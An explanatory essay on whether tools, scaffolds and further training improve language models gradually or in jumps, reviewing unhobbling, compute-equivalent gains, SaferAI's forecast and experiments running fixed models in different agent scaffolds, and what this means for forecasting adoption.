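# Do tools and scaffolding improve language models gradually or suddenly, and what does that mean for forecasting adoption?

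## What is added to a language model, and what counts as a sudden gain

A large language model is a computer program trained on billions or trillions of examples of writing and other data to predict what is likely to come next in a document. Engineers call the model at this stage a base model. It is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Products such as ChatGPT therefore combine a model that has had further training with ordinary software, which can include a chat window, a search engine, a place to run code and a store of notes from earlier sessions.

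These additions now account for much of the progress in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the main run and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Forecasters disagree about whether the resulting improvement is sudden or gradual. Some expect steps, in which an assistant that could only answer questions becomes able to do a job within a release or two. Others see smooth curves over the same period. The disagreement matters for predicting how fast people and firms will adopt AI, because sudden gains give firms little warning, which makes them harder to plan for than gradual ones.

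### One bug, fixed in a chat and by an agent

Suppose a programmer maintains a calendar library that crashes whenever someone enters 29 February. She pastes the error message and the function she suspects into a chat window, and the model produces a single reply. The reply may contain the right fix, but it is based only on what she pasted, so if the fault is in another file, the answer is a guess. She copies the change into her code, runs the tests, gets a second error and pastes that in too, because the model has no direct access to the program.

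Tool use lets a model call outside programs, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a browser, and read what they return. The model still only produces text. A second program around it, the scaffold, supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which the model acts (many engineers call it a harness). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request to run a command. For a request, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message with no further request.

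An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal without a human instruction at each one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the log of an agent fixing a bug from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from reported faults in open-source Python projects. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. The agent first listed the project's files, then wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the error in the bug report. Next, it edited the source code and ran the script again to check whether the error was gone. It submitted its fix after 12 steps, and the project's own tests passed.

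In the chat version, a wrong first guess goes back to the programmer, whereas in the loop it produces an error message that enters the prompt and that the model can use in its next attempt. The loop also has its own problems. Some of Anthropic's runs took more than 100 turns, others continued until they had used up the space available for text, and the model often submitted a fix as finished that then failed tests it could not see.

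That space is the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Every command's output makes the prompt longer. Codex handles this through compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the conversation history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, then continues. With a longer window, an agent can keep more of the program in context and work for longer before compaction is needed.

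Training in multi-step work is a different kind of addition because it changes the model itself. In one common method, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Models can differ greatly in habits that matter in long tasks, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. Anthropic's staff noticed that their upgraded model corrected itself more often than its predecessors and tried several solutions where the older models had repeated one mistake. They also got improvements from simple changes to the scaffold. Models sometimes lost track of file locations after moving between folders, so the engineers made the editing tool require a full path, which eliminated those errors without changing the model.

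### Unhobbling

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner traces AI progress to more computing power for training, better algorithms that get more out of the same computing power, and "unhobbling". Unhobbling, his name for this whole family of improvements, means removing the obvious handicaps a model starts out with, so that its "latent capabilities" come into use, and giving it tools. He claims this produces "step-changes in usefulness". He gives the example of a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. With a scratchpad, the same person does far better without having become any cleverer.

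He lists six kinds:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer (he credits this with making ChatGPT usable by ordinary people);
- chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers;
- scaffolding, for instance a set-up where one model drafts a plan, another proposes solutions and another criticises them;
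- tools, such as a web browser or a means of running code;
- longer context, which grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro;
- continued training after release, which in GPT-4's case raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 50% to 72%.

On this basis, he expects computing power and algorithms together to increase effective training compute roughly 100,000-fold from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, along trend lines that he treats as very steady. He also expects step changes in usefulness as chatbots become agents, and then something like a remote colleague. In mid-2024 he thought models still could not use a computer, think at length before answering, or work on their own for a week, and that they lacked long-term memory and any real knowledge of the user's firm. Developers have since supplied at least partial versions of several of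 these missing features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents with memory, browsers and a computer interface, and models that reason at length before they reply.

So the list has held up rather well as a list of things to build. Whether the gains came as steps is another matter, and the essay is loose on exactly this point. When Aschenbrenner writes that the improvements will be step changes, his comparison is with "GPT-6 + RLHF", meaning a future model with nothing but chatbot training. That sets two systems side by side at one date, one with the additions and one without. The gap between them could be enormous even if developers had closed it by a hundred small improvements spread evenly over three years. He also concedes that unhobbling is the hardest of his three sources to quantify, and that it might stall and leave the world with expert chatbots and no expert coworkers.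 (He makes a separate prediction, that economic value could jump because a drop-in worker would need so little integration, which concerns adoption more than capability.)

### Three changes that share the name

The word "latent" suggests an ability that the model already has but does not yet show. It fits the abilities a scratchpad brings out, but it fits less well when Aschenbrenner writes that a model may need to learn "a few extra skills" before it can run a long project, since the model does not have those skills yet. Unhobbling in his sense therefore covers at least two technical changes, bringing out existing abilities and teaching new ones, and in practice a commercial change usually accompanies them.

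A developer can put a new scaffold around an unchanged model. *SWE-agent* (2024) tested the effect of this by having two finished models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, fix software faults under several arrangements: one in which the model received retrieved files and answered without any interaction, one in which it worked through an ordinary Linux command line, and one in which it used an interface designed for it. Since each model stayed the same throughout, any difference in its score came from the scaffold. One of SWE-bench's public rankings instead runs every model in the same minimal loop, so that differences in score come from the models.

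Further training changes the model itself. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to separate the effect of such training from that of scaffolding on a set of moderately easy agent tasks. OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after the main run added 26 percentage points, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own efforts, which combined better prompts, better tools and extra computation at the time of use, added less. Aschenbrenner cites METR's work as showing a rise from 5% to nearly 40% through unhobbling, but most of the measured gain seems to have come from training, which only the developer could do. METR called the experiments preliminary and its own efforts modest, so a team that spent longer on the scaffold might have found a different split.

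A product change alters who can use an ability. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. If a company moves its coding agent from an expensive trial into every ordinary subscription, the number of users may multiply in a week without any change in test scores. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these tools, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released "terminal agents" in February, April and June of that year, respectively. These programs read and write files and run commands on the user's machine. He had expected them to be a niche product and was surprised at how much people were paying for them. Such a launch can introduce a new scaffold, a newly trained model and a new price on the same day, so a graph of user numbers alone would not show which one attracted users.

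The three also differ in timing. Anyone with access to last year's model can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon and try it. Training gains arrive when the developer releases a new version, and product gains arrive when the company chooses. Researchers sometimes group the technical changes as post-training enhancements. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* uses the term for tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. It compares these enhancements by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

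### Gradual and sudden

To call a change sudden is to compare it with something, and the comparison needs a quantity, an axis and an expected trend.

The quantity might be a benchmark score, a company's revenue or a count of users. A common one in this subject is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour. The choice of quantity matters a great deal because one quantity can jump when another does not. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes how a research group looked for jumps in the history of technology, uses the cotton gin as an example. One machine can change the cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory,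 the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries, and these need not all jump together.

The horizontal axis is usually calendar time, but it can also be training compute or the sequence of model releases. Progress plotted by release always looks a little like a staircase, because it changes only when a new model comes out.

For the trend, AI Impacts extends the earlier rate of progress, as a straight line or an exponential, and asks how long that rate would have taken to produce the new gain. It then subtracts the time that actually passed. In its own example a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. AI moves fast enough that months are the better unit:

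*size of jump = months of earlier trend that the gain represents − months that passed*

At its trend rate, a quantity that doubles every *D* months takes *D* × log₂(*b*/*a*) months to rise from *a* to *b*, and one that grows by *r* points a month takes (*b* − *a*)/*r* months.

Here is an invented case. A company releases a new coding agent three months after its last one.

| Quantity | Earlier trend | Old value | New value | Months of trend gained | Jump |
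|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | doubles every 6 months | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | 12 | 9 months |
| Score on bug-fixing tasks | rises 2 points a month | 40% | 52% | 6 | 3 months |
| Paying users | grow 10% a month | 1,000,000 | 1,331,000 | 3 | none |

If the earlier trend had continued, the time horizon would have reached about 85 minutes, so 240 minutes is a real surprise. The benchmark score is mildly surprising, and the user count is not surprising at all. Someone who reported only one row could accurately call the release a breakthrough or a non-event, depending on which row they chose.

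The answer also depends on the trend the analyst assumes. If the analyst had judged that the time horizon was doubling every four months, the same release would be a jump of five months. AI Impacts leaves such choices to the researcher's judgement. It reserves the word "robust" for jumps that depart clearly from an established trend, rather than points that miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. This caution matters for language models because their histories are short.

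The formula does not count delayed progress as a jump. If the company had released nothing for a year and then shipped the 240-minute agent, the formula would give zero, because twelve months of progress at the trend rate would have taken twelve months. A customer who switched from the old agent to the new one would still see a fourfold change at once. Capability forecasters can ignore that experience, but it probably matters for forecasting adoption.

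Quantities that start from zero need separate treatment. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts points out that the first unit of any new product is an infinite jump in the number of such products, but this jump is uninteresting. Revenue from terminal agents was bound to jump in 2025 because the category had barely existed before. AI Impacts suggests looking at a broader quantity with a longer history, arguing that anything important enough to care about should affect that too. For coding agents, this might be total spending on programming software or the time a team takes to close a bug report.

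Gradual progress can also be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably with years in between. The essay adds that progress could count as continuous in this sense even if the gap were shorter. A time horizon that doubled every month on a steady curve would be gradual by the formula but would leave most institutions no time to react.

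### From a single step to a population

The programmer with the calendar bug is near one end of a chain that runs from single steps to a whole population of adopters. A step, such as one command or one edit, is something the model gets right or wrong. Steps add up to a task, here repairing the library. A model release changes the success rate on many tasks at once, and a product makes the released model available in some scaffold at some price. An adopter, who may be this programmer or her employer, then decides how much of the work to hand over, if any. Most adoption forecasts describe the population of all such adopters. Each link has its own quantity and its own trend, and a smooth curve at one link can produce a jump at the next, or a jump can disappear before it reaches the population.

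## Measuring a tool or scaffold as extra training compute

A calculator raises a model's score on arithmetic and a browser raises its score on factual questions, but it is hard to compare ten points on one test with ten points on the other. Judging whether such additions bring gradual or sudden progress requires a common unit. In December 2023, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas proposed the compute-equivalent gain in their Epoch AI paper on post-training enhancements. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

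### How the calculation works

The calculation starts with a family of models that differ only in training compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Plot each model's benchmark score against its compute, on a scale where every equal step to the right is a tenfold increase. Then:

1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and record its score, *p*.
2. Add the enhancement to that model and record the new score, *p\**.
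3. Follow the curve for the plain models to the right until it reaches *p\**, and read off the compute at that point, *C′*.
4. Divide one by the other: *compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C*.

Suppose that plain models gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that one trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% alone and 54% with a code interpreter. The extra 14 points equal 14/20, or 0.7, of a tenfold step. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, a plain model would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to do as well, so the gain is about 5. In general, if scores rise by a constant *s* points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is 10^((*p\** − *p*)/*s*), where *p* is the score without the tool and *p\** is the score with it.

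Davidson and colleagues used only other people's published results. These seldom covered enough model sizes to draw a good curve, so they mostly reasoned that if a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain must be at least the ratio of their training compute. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second copy, trained to judge solutions, picked the most promising. Together they outscored the 175-billion-parameter version answering alone. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was over 26.

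### The estimates from 2023

Here is one example from each of the paper's five categories, with its costs:

| Category | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other programs | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
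| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that explores a branching tree of possible actions | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | A trained judge picks from 100 attempts | over 26 on mathematics problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | A small model learns from explanations written by a larger one | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |

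The scaffolding figure comes from comparing GPT-3.5 running inside LATS with GPT-4 given only a simple prompt with a few examples. GPT-3.5 did better on the programming problems. OpenAI never published the training compute of either model, so the tenfold ratio between them is an estimate.

Epoch AI's web summary gives two different ranges for the typical gain, "5 to 20x" in the subtitle and "between 5x and 30x" among the results. The paper's abstract explains the first pair. There, 5 and 20 are separate floors: most of the enhancements were worth more than 5, and some were worth more than 20. The second range describes where the estimates usually fell on benchmarks that suited the enhancement. It leaves out the extremes, such as Toolformer's lack of any significant gain in translation, despite having a translation program to call, and a figure above 3,900 for training GPT-3 to follow instructions.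 (The test for that last one was how often human raters preferred the answers, which is exactly what the training aimed at.)

The one-time compute required was usually below 1% of the original training compute. The compute required per use varied far more, from no increase to a hundredfold or two hundredfold increase. The estimates cover only computing, not staff time, which ran to thousands of hours for some of the data collection. Compute per use hardly matters for a demonstration, but a firm that wants to process a million documents needs it for every document.

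These numbers are out of date because the models are from 2023 or earlier, and the estimate for chain of thought looked doubtful even then. It came from PaLM, a Google model family whose largest model had too little training data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the estimated gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate on a newer family, they found a gain of between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, though these benchmarks also contained less mathematics.

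Later measurements are patchy. METR's experiment with GPT-4 allows a rough estimate. OpenAI's further training helped about as much as the move up from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so if that move took about ten times the compute, the further training was worth a factor of about 10. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) gives a central estimate of 10 for training in extended reasoning, with a range from 1 to 100. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared prices in 2026 and found that changing the scaffold of a current agent could in some cases make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, but they had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds were improving. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023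 and 2025. That estimate includes post-training but doesn't separate it from other improvements in software.

### Where the number misleads

A compute-equivalent gain depends as much on how much extra compute improves plain models as on how much the enhancement helps. In the invented example, 14 extra points were equivalent to 5 times the training compute. On a benchmark where plain models gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 14 points would be equivalent to about 630 times the compute, although the code interpreter would be no better. In the repeat estimates for chain of thought, one benchmark produced a gain of 0.05, which taken literally means that the technique did harm, although it added more than 10 points to the larger model's score. Without the technique, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher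 score corresponded to less compute.

Researchers also have reason to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it is favourable. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the estimates are more reliable in aggregate than individually. Averaging does reduce random error, but it doesn't remove this selection bias, which pushes most of the estimates upwards.

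The calculation has no answer for abilities that training alone cannot provide. No amount of training would let a model report this morning's exchange rate, run a program or save a file without a connection to the outside world. In these cases the curve for plain models never reaches the enhanced score, so there is no *C′* to read off. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many of the agent scaffolds they reviewed, which makes the measure weakest for the additions that turned chatbots into agents. They suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

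Some cases fall between these and the ordinary ones because a bigger model can learn to do what the scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to work without a scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded originals, while larger ones narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it, especially when the scaffold was simple. In such cases, the scaffold's gain is equivalent to a finite amount of extra training compute. The paper also proves, under an unproven assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold carrying out a search can solve problems that no model in a class limited to short written reasoning can solve.

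The gain from a tool or scaffold also depends on the model's size. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer were poor at learning to use their tools. A gain measured on one model therefore may not apply to its successor.

Finally, the gains from separate enhancements may not multiply. Two enhancements each worth 5 times the training compute would be worth 25 times together if one found missing information and the other caught slips in reasoning. If both caught the same slips, the pair might be worth little more than 5 times. The best controlled evidence concerns changes to the training process rather than tools. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with several such changes, separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7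 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Scaffolds may overlap less. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), 97% of the errors that a small model made unaided were fixed by at least one scaffold in a set. No single scaffold fixed that many, but this doesn't show that one system could combine them all.

### SaferAI's forecast

If enhancements keep appearing, a model will become more capable even if its developer never retrains it. This worries people who assess the risks of stolen or openly released models, because anyone with a copy can add next year's tools to it. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast the total gain grows. Their paper, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, was part of work on these risks for the organisation SaferAI.

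They listed 19 enhancements by date, from May 2020 to October 2023, and used each published gain to guess the gain on an "average task". WebGPT, a model trained to use a browser, had gains of over 15 on one question-answering test and over 220 on another. They estimated a gain of 20 for question answering in general, then cut it to 8 because browsing helps less with other kinds of work.

Within each of the five categories they kept a running total. A newcomer that overlapped with earlier entries counted only in part, through an exponent between 0 and 1. When Toolformer appeared, the total for tools stood at 9. They put Toolformer's own gain at 7 and its exponent at 0.3, so the new total was 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. To combine the categories, they ranked the totals from largest (*C₀*) to smallest (*C₄*) and discounted each more heavily than the one before:

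*total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13*

By late 2023 the five totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying them would give about 860 million, but the formula gives about 45,000. A straight line through the results over time rises by one order of magnitude a year, so each year an unchanged model would improve as much as if its training compute had increased tenfold.

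That result depends heavily on the 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. With 0.3, the growth is about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 it is about fortyfold. They also acknowledge that many of the inputs are quick guesses and that nobody has defined the average task. Newer enhancements often use more computing power each time they run, so part of the trend comes from that extra computing power. They may also have missed many enhancements whose gains nobody could quantify, and they guessed that these biases would roughly cancel out. They do not explain why the table's total for data jumps from 30 to 134 at an entry that, with its stated exponent of 0, should have added nothing.

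A more basic problem is that growth must slow at some point if the model stays the same. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, match GPT-4 at competitive programming. If they are right, the total gain on that task has a ceiling, and a trend line through three and a half years of data does not show where it is. They concluded that the field needed experiments with combinations of enhancements on fixed models, and that forecasters should mostly extrapolate raw scores instead. In May 2025 Lifland included the tenfold figure in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* but advised readers to take it "very lightly". That advice seems right, because the figure is decent evidence that gains accumulated quickly between 2020 and 2023 but poor evidence about the rate in 2026.

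### Many small gains or one large one

The same total gain can arrive smoothly or in a step, depending on how evenly it is spread across the enhancements. Suppose two years' worth of improvements arrive in one year, one every two months, and their gains multiply fully. If each of the six enhancements doubles effective compute, the total gain is 64-fold. The total is about the same if five of them add 15% each and the third to arrive multiplies effective compute by 32.

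| Month | Six equal gains | One dominant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 42 |
| 8 | 16 | 49 |
| 10 | 32 | 56 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 |

Both cases end with a compute multiplier of about 64. In the first, the multiplier doubles every two months, which adds 6 points each time on a benchmark that rises 20 points per tenfold increase. This growth is steady, so there is no jump relative to the earlier trend. In the second, the score rises by about a point every two months, except in month 6, when it rises 30 points. That rise reflects a 32-fold increase in the multiplier, which would have taken about 50 months at the earlier rate of 15% every two months. It took two, so the jump puts progress about 48 months ahead of the earlier trend.

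SaferAI's list looks more like the first column. It has entries in most half-years from late 2021, and several build on earlier ones, as LATS did on previous agent designs. This pattern is the best argument for expecting gradual progress from tools and scaffolds, because developers keep finding new ones at different times and no single one supplies most of the total. But the method also smooths the result. Its discounts shrink a large new gain in any category except the leading one, and using an average task spreads a narrow gain over work it doesn't affect. Browsing, for example, entered the total as a factor of 8, but it was immediately worth more than twice that to someone whose whole job was answering factual questions.

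Gains are not always so evenly shared, as the history of training methods shows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency up to 2023, and attributed 352-fold of it to the replacement of an older network design, the LSTM, by the Transformer, on which current language models run. Developers did not get that gain all at once, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was about 8-fold at the weakest performance level compared in the small experiments, 29-fold at a stronger one, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017. The rest came as training budgets grew. The larger figures are extrapolations from very small models, and nobody has shown that a scaffold behaves in the same way. The failures of small Toolformers suggest that some tools might, in which case even a dominant enhancement could take several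 generations of models to deliver its full benefit.

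## What the same model does in different scaffolds

If scaffolds cause sudden gains, the gains should appear when researchers keep the model fixed and change only the program around it. They have run this experiment many times. Some found no detectable difference between scaffolds, and others found gaps of 30 or 40 points on the same test.

### Commercial coding agents against simple loops

In February 2026, METR tested whether models have longer 50% time horizons in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products than in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and METR's Triframe scaffold.

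ReAct is the simplest of the four, a plain loop of actions and results. Codex is also a single loop, but it has a better file-editing tool and much longer standing instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code has similarly elaborate instructions, and its model can also start subagents, which search the code or plan the next steps separately from the main loop. Triframe uses several model calls for every action. One call suggests a strategy, a parallel set proposes actions, and another set rates them. The scaffold then carries out only the top-rated action.

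METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. Smaller checks on earlier models had shown no major improvement either.

A larger token budget barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR first allowed 8 million tokens, and because the results had not clearly levelled off by then, it ran the model again with 32 million. METR compared each product with the better of its two default scaffolds for that model, which preliminary measurements suggested was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. It tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than the version that OpenAI trained for Codex. That version might do better there, although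 METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

Both products are also meant mostly for interactive use, with a person checking the work along the way, but METR's tasks involve no person. GPT-5 ended many of its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user. The null result therefore applies to unattended work. A product that displays its changes clearly, or stops at the right moment for a decision, could save a programmer hours without scoring higher on this measure.

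*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern for shorter coding tasks. It ran three models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. If about half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is roughly 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. Inkling was the exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

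### Larger gaps on GAIA and older coding tests

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that may require browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and combining what the model finds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions in advance and then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The baseline scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

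On the harder of two levels of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, the largest gap in the study. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart on the same questions. The two structured scaffolds averaged 9 and 6 tool calls per attempt at this level, against 22 in ReAct. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination on the harder questions and also the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer.

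The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of planning. A software fault at Anthropic cut short many of Opus's attempts in the structured scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The true figure may lie between the two, because the fault could have affected harder questions more often. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two structured scaffolds helped Opus by nearly the same amount. The big difference is between them and ReAct, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the tools. Starace also switched off extended reasoning in every model, and a model that plans in its own reasoning might benefit less from a separate planner.

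Coding tests with older models show gaps of a similar size. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source agents, all running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 problems, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model under one scaffold is a limit of the scaffold.

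That conclusion is partly right. Repeated runs of one agent also solve somewhat different problems, so five runs in a single scaffold would together solve more than the best of them, and the comparison doesn't control for this. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) shows the size of both effects on SWE-bench's public leaderboard. When a model appeared in at least two scaffolds, its best and worst scores were typically 15.6 points apart. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points, and in one of the five cases by 23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and ranged from 34% to 63%. Scaffolds clearly mattered for these models, but the gap between the best and worst of nine entries overstates what someone gains by moving from one ordinary scaffold to another.

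### Long tasks and limited context

An agent that reads a lot has to decide what to keep in its context window. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) studied this by keeping the task the same and adding more material to read. In one task, the agent collects final-exam details from course pages and emails and puts them in a spreadsheet, and the researchers can add any number of courses and irrelevant announcements. Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct succeeded 96% of the time with about 8,000 tokens of material and 34% of the time with 128,000.

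One remedy is programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. This keeps intermediate output out of the context and can make searches more thorough. An ordinary agent searching a shop's catalogue fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. A program can loop through every page. Opus's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 34% to 40% with Zeng and colleagues' version of this tool, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's version.

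Claude Agent, Anthropic's ready-made scaffold, lowered the score to 26.7%, even though it can start subagents and condense the history, which should help on these tasks. Judging by the logs, this seems to be because the model misused subagents on some tasks. It started many of them to collect information about quizzes and assignments but did not give them the tools they needed, so they returned nothing useful. The main agent then had to do the work itself with much of its context already full, and it eventually made up some of the details. There were only 75 runs at this length, so the drop amounts to five or six tasks and its size is uncertain. Still, the result shows that an extra feature can lower the score if the model uses it badly.

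Context management also separates two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other developers' models, which is sensible, but anyone estimating what a customer could get out of Astra also needs the 99.9% figure.

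### Fit between the scaffold and the model's training

Developers often train a model in a particular scaffold, and it can learn habits that work only there. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models that had received further training for software work, much of it on records collected in a scaffold called OpenHands. One of them, based on Qwen3-32B, solved 52.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, 44.2% in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenCode. Without the extra training, the same base model scored 29.0%, 23.2% and 18.4%, so the training nearly doubled its score in OpenHands but more than halved it in OpenCode. Each of the four trained models did worse in at least one scaffold that was new to it.

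A good fit may also explain why some developers' own scaffolds do much better than neutral ones, contrary to METR's result. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a model has to find an input that sends a program down a chosen path. Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 16.7% of cases (10 successes) in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% (1 success) in a neutral one called Terminus 2. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 13.3% (8 successes) and 0%. The counts are small, and two models are too few to establish a rule. Zeng and colleagues suspect that fit also explains the 9-point gap between the two versions of programmatic tool calling, because Anthropic's version is probably closer to the set-up in which it trained Claude. Anthropic has not published the details, so this is a guess. A shared developer doesn't guarantee a good fit, since Claude Agent also comes from Anthropic.

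The mismatch is probably smaller for a model with broad training. The two models METR tested worked about as well in scaffolds nobody had tuned for them as in their developers' own products.

### When the scaffold contains part of the answer

The largest average gains in these experiments come from scaffolds that do some of the reasoning for the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The tests measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Each strong model received 195 questions with answers, tried its scaffold on them and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then tested the weak model in the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

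GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four tests on its own and 76% across all the scaffolds, with 91% in the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold helped more here than a bigger model. But some of the gain came from code rather than better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. Of its 57 scaffolds, 31 included code that solved some questions by fixed rules. In one of the four tests, BigToM, most questions depend on whether a character saw something change, which is regular enough for ordinary code to work out the answer. The scaffolds that GPT-5.5 wrote got every question on that test right.

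Task-specific rules in a scaffold are fine if the aim is to get the work done. A firm that classifies invoices has no reason to care whether the model or a rule recognises the supplier. But the rules will only help with the tasks they were written for. A scaffold that improves how a model's context is managed may well help with other tasks, whereas code that detects whether a character saw a box move will not.

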